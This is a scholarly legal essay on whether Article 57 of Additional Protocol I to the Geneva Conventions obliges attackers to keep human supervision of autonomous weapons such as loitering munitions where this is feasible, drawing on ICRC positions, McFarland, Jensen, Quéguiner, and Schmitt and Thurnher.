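# Human supervision of autonomous weapons as a feasible precaution under Article 57

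## Article 57, feasibility and what supervision consists of

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attacking forces to take precautions to spare civilians. Lawyers and governments disagree about what it requires of forces that use autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Some argue that the attacker must, where practicable, have someone who can watch the weapon and stop it.

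Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, which circles over an area until its sensors detect something matching a stored description of a target, in this case an army troop carrier, and then dives onto it. The commander has checked the area and has good reason to think it empty of civilians. Half an hour later, a bus full of civilians turns onto the road below. If an operator is watching video from the munition and recognises the bus, the operator can call off the attack. If nobody has had contact with the munition since launch, the passengers' lives depend on whether the bus resembles a troop carrier in shape and heat, and on how close it is to a real one when the munition dives.

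Article 57 may require an attacker to keep an operator who can observe an autonomous weapon and its target area after activation and stop the weapon in time, if this is practicable and would reduce harm to civilians. If either condition is not met, there is no duty to supervise under this argument, though every other rule on attacks still applies. This conditional duty is much weaker than a legal requirement for human judgement in every attack, whether or not it is feasible.

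### Activation, strike and what the user cannot know

Governments had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon when Bruun, Bo and Goussac surveyed the debate in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023). Many use one close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs how wars are fought) but cannot make it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Activation is the moment after which the weapon can strike without further human action. A strike is a single application of force. It may come seconds or many hours after activation, and one activation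 may lead to several strikes or none.

Between activation and strike, the weapon's sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of object. This process doesn't have to be sophisticated, and the ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles as autonomous weapons. It excludes drones that fly themselves while a pilot picks the target, and software that only advises a human on what to hit.

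The user of an autonomous weapon therefore chooses a description, an area and a period, and what the weapon strikes then depends on the environment. The ICRC's earlier report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of a loitering munition that homes in on radars. Such a weapon can be extremely reliable, always detecting the right kind of radar signal and diving on it. It can also be predictable in a narrow sense, because the user knows exactly what process leads to a strike. But the user does not know which radar the munition will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. A bus can also drive into the path of a long-range missile during its flight, but whoever launched the missile chose a particular target and could examine that place beforehand. The user of the loitering munition has to consider every place in the area.

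The ICRC concludes that the user must judge at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes that a person could reasonably foresee. In one of its examples, activating a weapon against troop carriers is itself an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set off strikes. Another example, similar to that of the bus, is a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

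The case tests Article 57 only if the bus was somewhat unexpected. If the road was a known bus route, the commander should not have activated the munition there, and the absence of an operator is not the main thing wrong with the attack. One could reply that a supervisor who would dependably stop such strikes changes what the commander ought to expect, but that reply depends heavily on the supervisor being that reliable.

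### What Article 57 asks of an attacker

The official text of Article 57, reproduced in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), sets out a general duty of care and then several specific duties. In its position paper, the ICRC pairs each of these duties with a numbered rule from its study of customary law.

| Duty | Place in Article 57 | ICRC customary rule |
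|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | 57(1) | 15 |
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Assess the expected civilian harm, and do not launch the attack if it would be excessive beside the military advantage | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 18 |
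| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Between targets that offer a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least | 57(3) | 21 |

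The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the obvious basis for an argument about supervision, since nobody can call off a strike without some means of doing so. Article 57 does not specify who must carry out this duty, whereas the three duties under 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The word "feasible" appears in the duties on verification and on the choice of weapons, but not in the duty to cancel or suspend. The ICRC nonetheless restates the latter as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack.

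Article 57(4) requires only "reasonable" precautions in operations at sea or in the air. A flying munition that dives on a road still comes under the fuller list of precautions, because Article 49 applies the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians to all attacks from the air against objectives on land.

Article 49 also defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, including in defence. The definition was not written for weapons that may strike long after activation, and it leaves open when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation. In a 2019 submission quoted by Bruun and colleagues, the United States said that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Some of the lawyers at the workshop behind their study held that every shot is an attack. This matters for the bus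 because each new attack requires a fresh legal assessment and fresh precautions. The dispute matters less for the duty of constant care, which covers "military operations" generally and applies even before an attack begins.

### What counts as feasible

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". The accepted definition comes from two later treaties on particular weapons, both from 1980. Article 3(4) of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* and Article 1(5) of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* describe feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in light of all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Each protocol defines the term for its own weapons, but the ICRC cites both, together with the 1996 revision of the mines protocol, as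 the meaning of feasibility for precautions in attack generally.

Under the definition, a precaution can be technically possible without being feasible. A video link, for example, may give away the launch crew's position, and the danger to the crew is a military consideration that counts against using it. The danger to the people on the bus goes into the same assessment, so a disadvantage to the attacker does not by itself make a precaution infeasible. The definition gives no formula for weighing one danger against the other. According to Bruun and colleagues, feasibility usually depends on the military advantage the attacker seeks, the risk to its own forces, the nature of the target, the technical characteristics of the weapon, and whether some other means would achieve the same thing. Experts and governments largely agree that nobody can settle feasibility in the abstract. A conditional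 duty to supervise will therefore bind in some attacks and not in others, even for the same model of munition.

Feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, not on what is learned later. The commander has to decide on the information reasonably available, so the presence of a bus that no reasonable check would have revealed does not show that the check was inadequate.

It is harder to say at what point feasibility should be judged. Suppose a unit has munitions that nobody can contact after launch. On the day of the attack it cannot supervise them, and the most one can ask is whether it had another weapon available. A year earlier, its government might easily have bought a version with a communications link. The experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions does not, on its face, concern how states design weapons. Some still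 thought that a state developing autonomous weapons has to preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others regarded a built-in fail-safe as merely one characteristic for the commander to weigh when choosing a weapon.

### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the Wikipedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Türkiye have not signed it. For these states, the duty to take precautions rests on customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

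The relevant customary rules are chiefly Rules 15 to 19 in the ICRC's numbering, which range from constant care to cancelling or suspending an attack. They follow the treaty closely, but the ICRC wrote the wording itself. A government outside the Protocol can accept that custom requires precautions and still dispute how a particular rule is worded, which makes it harder to hold that government to an inference from the exact words of Article 57. Custom also matters for states that ratified the Protocol, because the Protocol covers international armed conflicts, while the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply to civil wars, as the ICRC notes in its legal casebook.

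### What supervision consists of

The ICRC's 2019 report, which draws on a meeting with robotics and AI specialists, breaks effective supervision into situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. An operator with a screen and a stop button may still lack the awareness or time to supervise effectively.

The operator must be continuously aware of both the weapon and the place it may strike. An operator who receives the munition's position and status but no picture of the road may know that it is about to dive without knowing that it is diving on a bus. The operator also needs some idea of what the munition will do next in order to judge when to intervene.

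The operator can intervene from the moment they could first recognise the bus until the last moment when a command can still change where the munition lands. Recognising the bus, deciding what to do and the delay on the link all take up some of this time. Designers have some influence over how long the operator has. The ICRC suggests safeguards that would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before the weapon starts an attack.

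A supervisor needs a permanent communication link to control a weapon operating at a distance, but may be able to use physical controls on one close by. The supervisor's command must also have a safe result. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, as the ICRC points out, and a munition that breaks off its dive should come down away from civilians.

If any of these is missing, the passengers are no better off than without an operator. The ICRC describes supervision as a minimum requirement and "no panacea" even when all of them are present, partly because people tend to trust machines too much.

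Supervision in this sense differs from approving each strike. The ICRC reported in 2019 that some countries had sentry guns at their borders that could pick out human targets by themselves but could not fire until a person authorised the shot. If that person is distracted or unsure, the gun does not fire. On the definition above, such a gun is not an autonomous weapon, because a human must act before each strike. A supervised autonomous weapon needs no human input to strike, so an operator who hesitates over the bus for too long has in effect let the strike go ahead. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

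If an operator has no contact with a munition after activation, people must make every judgement before launch. A timer may destroy the munition after an hour, which limits how long it can do harm, but the timer cannot respond if a bus drives into the target area. A supervised weapon ends up in the same position if its link fails during flight. The operator can then do nothing more, and the outcome depends on the link-loss default, the setting someone chose beforehand that makes the munition strike anyway, hold fire or destroy itself.

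## What the duty to cancel or suspend an attack implies

Article 57 does not mention operators, video feeds or communication links. The argument for supervision starts from Article 57(2)(b), under which an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful, and works back to what an attacker needs in order to comply:

1. An attacker must stop an attack once its unlawfulness becomes apparent.
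2. Its unlawfulness can become apparent only to someone who can observe the weapon and the place it may strike, or who hears from someone who can.
3. Only someone who can still intervene can stop the attack.
4. An attacker who needlessly gives up both abilities has ensured that nobody will ever carry out the duty, whatever happens in the target area.
5. The attacker must therefore keep both abilities where this is practicable.

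The legal scholar McFarland (2022), in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, reaches a similar position from IHL as a whole. IHL does not prescribe any type or degree of human intervention, but it places its duties on people, and McFarland infers that those people must remain able in practice to carry them out. They need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour and surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

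One person can observe an attack while another intervenes in it. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) retells a scenario by the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot attacks a position in weather too poor to see it properly. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance and checks that a targeting cell made beforehand. If headquarters learned that civilians had arrived, it could still radio the pilot. The duty to cancel therefore requires someone who knows that circumstances have changed and a way to get that information to the weapon in time.

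The last step of the argument is the doubtful one. Even if nobody will ever carry out the duty, it may not follow that the attacker must keep the means of carrying it out. In many countries a driver who comes upon a road accident has to stop and help, but nobody has to look for accidents. If the duty to cancel works like that, an attacker who never learns about the bus has not broken it, and perhaps neither has an attacker who arranged things so that nobody would learn about it.

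### Two readings of "if it becomes apparent"

On a narrow reading, Article 57(2)(b) binds only people who happen to learn that an attack is unlawful and are able to stop it. On a wide reading, it also requires the attacker to preserve the ability to find out that an attack is unlawful and to stop it.

The two readings can give different results when the facts of the bus case change. If the operator sees the bus on video and lets the munition dive, that is a breach of Article 57(2)(b) under both readings. If the operator switches the video off during the flight to avoid having to decide, that is still a breach under the wide reading, but one is hard to establish under the narrow reading because nothing ever became apparent. If the munition has a working link but the unit launches it in a mode without contact because nobody wanted to make the effort to watch, there is a breach only under the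 wide reading. If the unit owns only munitions that nobody can contact, it has no means of supervision to preserve, so even the wide reading requires little of it, although the commander may still have to use a different weapon or call off the launch.

At first sight, the wording favours the narrow reading. A few lines earlier, the drafters imposed a duty to seek information by requiring those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" their targets. They did not repeat that phrase in the duty to cancel or suspend.

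Another good explanation of the clause does not depend on equipment. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, concedes that the clause can look redundant, since other rules already prohibit attacks on civilians. It is useful because the people who plan modern attacks are often not the people who carry them out, and it stops a pilot or tank driver from using orders as an excuse. According to Quéguiner, it imposes a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, acquires information that the planners did not have. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Quéguiner cites, likewise applies the clause to planners but chiefly to those who execute attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert manual on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, similarly requires people who were not involved in planning an attack to act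 "should information come to their attention".

The text also gives the wide reading some support. The clause does not name the person who must cancel, so one can read it as binding the attacking side as a whole. That side could hardly excuse itself by saying that it had left nobody in a position to act. The clause also appears in a list that begins "the following precautions shall be taken", and precautions are normally taken in advance.

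Two of Quéguiner's examples support the wide reading, though less than they seem to. In the first, a tank driver about to shell a bridge notices a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver must at least suspend the attack, and may not carry on in "wilful blindness". The phrase suggests that refusing to know is no defence, but this driver has already seen the crowd.

The other example is NATO's attack on vehicle convoys in Yugoslavia on 14 April 1999. After several strikes, NATO planners began to doubt that the convoys were military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large ones. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled all further attacks when its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. The facts became apparent because NATO checked, but it checked because its planners already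 had doubts. The case shows less about what a force must do to remain able to form such doubts.

Bruun and colleagues report that a number of states do find a requirement of real-time human involvement in the application of force, and that they derive it especially from the duty to cancel. In support, the study cites the 1987 commentary, which observes that an attacker using longer-range weapons may have no direct view of the target because of distance or darkness, in which case "even greater caution is required". That is sensible, but the commentary does not say that this caution must take the form of a communications link to the weapon. An attacker can also show greater caution by checking the area more thoroughly before launch, or by not launching.

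The drafting record doesn't help much either. The provision was Article 50 in the *Draft additional protocols*, and Jensen quotes Swiss criticism of it at the diplomatic conference. The Swiss delegation thought the words "those who plan or decide" were ambiguous and might burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar points. According to the 1987 commentary, most delegations nonetheless wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to take grave decisions. The disagreement was about which ranks should bear the duties of planners and deciders in Article 57(2)(a), and none of these statements addresses whether an attacker must preserve the means of cancelling an attack.

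### What "everything feasible" adds

The ICRC sometimes departs from the treaty's wording and says that an attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. That version seems to settle the matter in favour of the wide reading, because keeping a link open is a feasible step towards cancelling an attack, and it has to be taken before anyone sees a reason to cancel. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, a casebook entry, says only that attackers must cancel an attack that turns out to be prohibited.

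The paraphrase also weakens the duty in one respect, because it requires an operator who has seen the bus only to do what is feasible to stop the attack, whereas the treaty requires the operator to stop it.

The wide reading needs that weakening, because if Article 57(2)(b) required attackers to preserve the means of cancelling regardless of feasibility, every attack with a weapon that nobody can recall would break it. Supporters of the wide reading must therefore take the word "feasible" either from the ICRC's wording, as a statement of custom, or from the neighbouring duties on verification and choice of weapons. The second source is safer if a state disputes the ICRC's wording, but the argument then rests largely on those other duties.

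Some states and experts start instead from the duty of constant care in Article 57(1), according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study that shares its title with the ICRC's position paper. They argue that if care must be constant, someone has to keep making the legal assessment throughout the weapon's operation. This indirectly requires some form of direct supervision and the possibility of intervening. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supports this argument for cyber operations, since it takes "constant" to require situational awareness at all times, not only during preparation.

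Other states and experts reply that an attacker need only take precautions that are feasible at the time of the attack. In their view, the attacker must assess the weapon's foreseeable effects in the expected circumstances and consider other weapons and tactics that would do less harm. Boulanin and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear whether "at the time" means when the weapon is activated or when it reaches the target area.

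Article 57(2)(b) by itself seems to support a position between the two readings. Interpreters have to read treaties in good faith, and it is hard to see how an operator who turns off the video to avoid knowing has complied in good faith. A general duty to provide for supervision wherever practicable would go further. It has a firmer basis in constant care or in the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm, which is the basis of the ICRC's own argument. The duty to cancel still matters to those arguments because it explains what supervision is for.

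### Weapons that nobody can recall

Armies have always used weapons that they could not call back. Jensen gives the examples of a missile and a field gun, and quotes a remark by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that being unable to abort after launch has been the essence of projectile weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. Governments can't have meant to outlaw all artillery shells and unguided rockets, which were in wide use when they adopted Article 57 in 1977. So the duty to cancel cannot require an attacker to be able to cancel at every moment until impact. For Jensen, the person aiming such a weapon must keep applying the law, and call off the attack if necessary, up to the point of launch.

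The strongest counterexample to the argument for supervision is a shell, which nobody can recall once it is fired. If using one is lawful, then using a loitering munition that nobody can recall may be lawful too.

Feasibility is part of the answer. The conditional duty applies only where supervision is practicable, which it is not for ordinary shells, because the crew of a field gun cannot steer or stop a shell after firing it. A unit that turns off its munition's link, however, gives up a means of supervision that it had.

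The duration of an attack also matters. Suppose a shell takes 40 seconds to land and the bus travels at 50 kilometres an hour. The bus covers about 550 metres in that time, so a gun crew with an observer who can see a kilometre of road in each direction can be fairly sure that no bus will arrive before the shell does. If a munition searches for half an hour, the same bus can cover 25 kilometres, and the commander would need to know about every vehicle within that distance that might come this way to have the same assurance. A commander able to recall the shell would therefore rarely learn anything new during its flight, but should expect new facts to emerge while the munition searches.

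Lawyers who disagree about supervision accept that the time before an attack matters. Quéguiner cites the view that an attacker has to update its information if some time has passed between the decision and the attack, in case the nature of the target has changed. This view concerns verification, but it fits the munition well, and an attacker with no contact with the weapon cannot act on an update. Even Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who defend unsupervised weapons, say in *Out of the Loop* that the longer it is since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon programmed with information about how people in an area usually move about, which may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

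However, autonomous weapons aren't the only weapons that can strike long after launch. The American AGM-129A cruise missile, which Schmitt and Thurnher mention, had a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 500 miles an hour, it would take four hours to fly that far, and a great deal can change at the target in that time. Whoever launches such a missile does know the particular target, but that difference is unrelated to flight time and doesn't help civilians who move into the target area after launch.

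Mines are a harder case still because they stay in place far longer than any munition can circle, and McFarland notes that they may do so for a considerable time without direct supervision. Governments later wrote separate treaties about mines, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the general rules alone. But few people argue that Article 57(2)(b) makes every unsupervised anti-tank mine unlawful, and it would be a difficult argument to make.

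The reply also gives no cut-off. A munition that searches a small, empty area for two minutes is closer to a shell than to a munition that searches a district all afternoon. An attacker can therefore also meet the concern by shortening the search and shrinking the area until little can change, and may then not need an operator at all.

McFarland responds to these cases by treating intervention as risk management. Some treaty provisions seem to call for a very high degree of intervention, but armed forces use much less in practice, and autonomy may reduce the need for it without making an unlawful result more likely. McFarland therefore sets no single minimum for all weapons. The person responsible has to monitor for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and respond to them. McFarland lists some risks peculiar to autonomous weapons: their control software is complex,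 automated systems tend to fail in situations their designers did not prepare them for, and a failure may continue if nobody can intervene, with the weapon repeating the same mistake elsewhere.

This approach gives sensible results for shells and two-minute searches. It requires a commander to consider the risk and the capacity to intervene together, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable without that capacity.

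### When the attack begins

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend "an attack" applies only once an attack is in progress, or at least in preparation. The exact definition of when an attack begins hardly matters for a rifle, but for a loitering munition it may shift the start by hours.

Boulanin and colleagues set out two ways to determine when an attack starts. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. For a mine, this could be when soldiers lay it or when a vehicle approaches. For an autonomous weapon, it could be when the weapon selects someone to strike, when it identifies them as a possible target, or as early as activation, because everyone in the area is then potentially in danger. The other way is to look for the act that triggers the attack. The 1996 revision of the mines protocol treats any placement of a mine as a use of it, and activating an autonomous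 weapon is the act most like placing a mine. Boulanin and colleagues allow a possible exception for weapons activated far away that start searching only when they arrive.

Suppose the commander activates the munition at 10:00, the bus turns onto the road at 10:30, and the munition dives at 10:31.

If the attack began at 10:00, it was already under way when the bus appeared, and the duty to cancel applies for the whole 31 minutes. This reading best supports the argument for supervision, since the attacker knows in advance that the attack will be long and that things may change during it. However, it also allows the attacker to make the full legal assessment once, at 10:00, and say that no new one is due later. The longer the attack and the wider the area, the more that single assessment has to cover. The advocacy group Article 36, whose paper Bruun and colleagues cite, has warned that an attack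 must have some boundaries or it will undermine the structure of the law.

If the attack began only with the dive, no attack was in progress at 10:30. The duty to cancel then applies for only a few seconds, during which the munition is much like a shell. An attacker could therefore argue that Article 57(2)(b) has almost no bearing on autonomous search. But the same view makes every strike a new attack, for which the people who plan or decide upon it must carry out the tasks in Article 57(2)(a) afresh. If nobody is in contact with the munition at 10:31, either somebody completed those tasks half an hour earlier or nobody did. A lawyer who insists on a fresh human assessment for each strike goes beyond the conditional duty and adopts the human-judgement requirement, while one who accepts the earlier assessment is again close to the view that activation is what counts.

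On the American position, one firing may be only part of an attack. In an assault that uses twenty munitions against an armoured column, the whole assault could then be the attack, and a commander who learns of civilians on the road could suspend it by not launching the remaining munitions. Whether the commander must also be able to call back those already in the air depends again on how Article 57(2)(b) is read.

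On any of these views, the duty of constant care fills some of the gaps, because it applies to military operations in general and not only to attacks. The half hour of searching is plainly part of a military operation, even if it is not yet an attack. Quéguiner also argues that the duty can create legal obligations on its own.

A smaller problem for anyone who does supervise is deciding when an attack has ended. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an attack could end when the weapon is switched off or destroyed, runs out of ammunition, or stops searching. An operator who tells the munition to hold off while the bus passes may have either suspended the attack or ended it. The difference matters because a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while a resumed one may not. The same uncertainty arises if the operator changes the target profile during the flight.

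### Schmitt and Thurnher's defence of weapons without supervision

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* in reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They expected operational pressure to push the United States towards weapons without human control, for three reasons. Remotely operated aircraft need a lot of people, and one estimate puts the crew and support for a Predator drone at 55 or more. An enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and aircraft. Combat may also become too fast for human operators to keep up.

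Jamming and speed are also good arguments that supervision is sometimes infeasible. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, a link may not be practicable, and if the engagement lasts two seconds, a supervisor could do nothing useful with a link. Staffing counts as a military consideration, but it is a weaker argument because supervising a munition for half an hour doesn't take 55 people. None of these arguments justifies omitting supervision when the link works, the engagement is slow and an operator is free.

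Schmitt and Thurnher argue that humans still make the judgements the law requires, only earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. They regard the commander's order as the decisive moment. The commander has to understand the weapon's physical limits and the values its programmers have built into it, and judge whether it will perform lawfully in that place. Under water or under heavy jamming, where nobody can adjust the weapon after launch, the launch is likely to be the last opportunity for such a decision. The legal test is then whether the decision to launch was reasonable, given how changeable the environment was and how much of it the weapon could assess.

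Schmitt and Thurnher also accept a substantial limit. They argue that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if it can be expected to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, and using the human-controlled one would neither reduce the chance of success nor put its operator at significant risk. They derive this from the duty to choose the least harmful means. They list the duty to cancel among the precautions, but their argument does not depend on it.

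They had two different weapons in mind, which can be hard to compare because one may have better sensors and the other a smaller warhead. But one can also apply their test to a single munition with its link switched on or off, where the only difference is whether an operator can step in. If switching the link on would save civilians without any military disadvantage, their test requires it. This is very close to the conditional duty to supervise, even though both authors oppose a ban.

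Schmitt and Thurnher's main objection to a ban is that an autonomous weapon may sometimes cause less harm than the human-controlled alternative, for instance because its sensors are more discriminating or because it makes better decisions in dangerous, rapidly changing surroundings. In such cases, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious objection to requiring human control in every attack, but not to the conditional duty, which lapses wherever supervision would not reduce harm.

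### Whether a weapon can cancel its own attack

A munition might be able to recognise the bus and break off the attack by itself. If it does so reliably, it is unclear why an operator should also have to watch.

Article 57(2)(b) does not say who must cancel an attack, which leaves room for the weapon itself to do so. In a 2020 submission that Bruun and colleagues describe, Germany argued that human intervention is not necessarily required if users have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and in line with the law and their intentions, and that the weapon may deactivate itself if necessary. Schmitt and Thurnher describe "shut-down criteria", thresholds at which the weapon must disengage or ask a human for guidance. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable person with the same information would.

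Jensen argues that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, and that states should test for this when they review a new weapon, but that a human doesn't have to decide when to do so. This is a demanding position for someone who opposes requiring human judgement. Jensen accepts that nobody can recall a shell, but gives no explicit reason for holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard.

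Boulanin and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to two views of IHL. Some people think it regulates effects, so any mixture of humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires human beings to make certain evaluations. A working abort function can be enough on the first view but never on the second. The conditional duty to supervise does not depend on choosing between these views, because it requires an operator only where one would reduce civilian harm. In practice, applying the duty depends on what an operator would notice that the munition would not detect.

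A human operator would often catch recognition errors that an automated abort function can miss. If the abort function uses the same heat sensor and software as the targeting function, whatever makes a bus look like a troop carrier will usually cause both to fail. A second sensor of a different kind would help, as would an operator watching video, provided the operator is paying attention and does not simply trust the machine.

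Judging whether expected harm is excessive is a different problem, because someone has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which depends on the wider battle. Schmitt and Thurnher thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this soon. They proposed that humans set a limit in advance, such as one civilian death for an attack on a tank during intense fighting, and adjust it remotely if the situation changed. Software has improved enormously since then, but even an excellent program can't take account of information it doesn't have. If a munition is cut off from its headquarters, its program can't factor in an enemy brigade's surrender ten minutes earlier.

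Under Jensen's formula, the weapon must be able to cancel an attack on the basis of evidence it develops internally or evidence "provided externally". It therefore needs at least a channel for incoming messages, even if nobody is monitoring the attack. Without one, a munition that can always tell a bus from a troop carrier will still attack a troop carrier that headquarters has just learned is evacuating a village.

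## The ICRC's argument for choosing a weapon that can be supervised

In its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, delivered to governments in Geneva in March 2019, the ICRC said that autonomous weapons must stay under human supervision. It based this mainly on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Its position paper of October 2025 relies much more on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the duty to take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics. The later argument is more modest, but an attacker will find it much harder to avoid.

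### What the ICRC told governments in 2019

The ICRC was addressing the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ICRC described supervision as one element of human control, alongside predictable and reliable weapons and limits on where and for how long they operate. It said the operator needs situational awareness, enough time to act, and a link through which they can cancel a strike or change its criteria.

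An attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so it must follow events after deciding to attack. From this, the ICRC concluded that weapons "must remain under human supervision" and must permit the user, "where feasible", to cancel, suspend or modify an attack until its execution. This is the wide reading of Article 57(2)(b), under which the attacker must preserve the means of cancelling.

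On a strict reading, "where feasible" applies to cancelling, not supervising, so someone would always have to watch, even if they couldn't act on what they saw. The ICRC probably didn't mean that, because earlier in the same statement it said only that constant supervision "may be required".

The ICRC then conceded that autonomy may itself make precautions unfeasible. If a weapon finds and hits its target within two seconds, nobody has time to stop it, so a duty to do what is feasible appears to require nothing. The ICRC did not resolve this problem, but said that an autonomous weapon would not always rule out precautions and asked governments for their views.

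The ICRC considers that using an autonomous weapon "would likely be unlawful" if nobody can cancel or suspend its attack and there is a reasonable likelihood that circumstances will change enough to make the attack unlawful. If nobody could call it off, a munition that circles for half an hour over the roads around a town would probably fail this test, while one that searches a stretch of empty desert for two minutes would probably pass. The test gives little guidance for cases in between, because the ICRC did not say what counts as a "reasonable likelihood". It named some things that raise the risk, chiefly a changeable environment and a long gap between activation and the use of force, and admitted that it is hard to pinpoint how much predictability the law requires.

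The test also leaves out feasibility. If the enemy is jamming every frequency and civilians are likely to arrive, nobody can supervise the munition, but under the test launching it would probably still be unlawful. A duty to supervise only when feasible would lapse in that situation. The stricter result makes sense if it rests on the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks, which doesn't depend on what is practicable, but the duty to cancel can't justify it alone.

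The ICRC thought an attacker could rarely rely instead on shortening the search and shrinking the area until little is likely to change. In its view, most battlefields are so unpredictable that these limits alone would keep the risk acceptable only "in the narrowest of circumstances".

### Feasible compared with what?

Suppose the commander in the bus case has two kinds of loitering munition in the same truck. They have the same range, sensor and warhead, but only one has a communications link. The commander chooses the one without a link because it is slightly quicker to set up, and half an hour later the bus turns onto the road. Was it feasible to have an operator watching?

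Whether supervision was feasible depends on the baseline, the point from which one judges feasibility. It was not feasible once the munition was in the air, because the munition has no link, but it was feasible while the commander was still standing at the truck.

If feasibility is judged only after the weapon is chosen, an attacker can avoid a precaution by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible. The faster and more independent the weapon, the fewer precautions the attacker would have to take. A driver who sets off in a car without brakes can't excuse running the first crossing by saying the car couldn't stop, and it would be strange if an attacker could excuse hitting a bus by saying the weapon couldn't be stopped.

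The ICRC answered this in its position paper, which it reissued in December 2025 with an executive summary and editorial changes. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that would reduce the risk to civilians and is feasible in the circumstances of the attack, including one that would have been feasible with another weapon or tactic. One of its examples is a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for anyone to intervene. Another is a weapon that makes it impossible to warn civilians effectively, perhaps because the user doesn't know where it will strike.

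The rules on precautions "may require" attackers to choose a different weapon if they could feasibly use one that allows a person to intervene before the strike, and could thereby minimise civilian harm. The alternative may be a weapon that isn't autonomous. When the choice is between two autonomous weapons, as in the truck example, the ICRC says the duty may in some circumstances require the one that allows rapid intervention and deactivation.

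The treaty text supports this answer well. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) concerns precautions "in the choice of means and methods of attack", so it applies while the attacker still has a choice. This answer doesn't depend on an unwritten duty to preserve a link, as the wide reading of Article 57(2)(b) does. The duty falls on those who plan or decide upon the attack, so the commander at the truck can't leave the matter to an operator who will never have a screen.

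Under Article 57, the commander has to ask which available weapons and tactics could achieve the objective, how much civilian harm to expect from each, and whether the less harmful ones are practicable. Supervision affects only the estimate of harm, so a communications link counts only to the extent that the operator can be expected to reduce that harm. An unsupervised munition that searches for two minutes may therefore be preferable to a supervised one that searches all afternoon.

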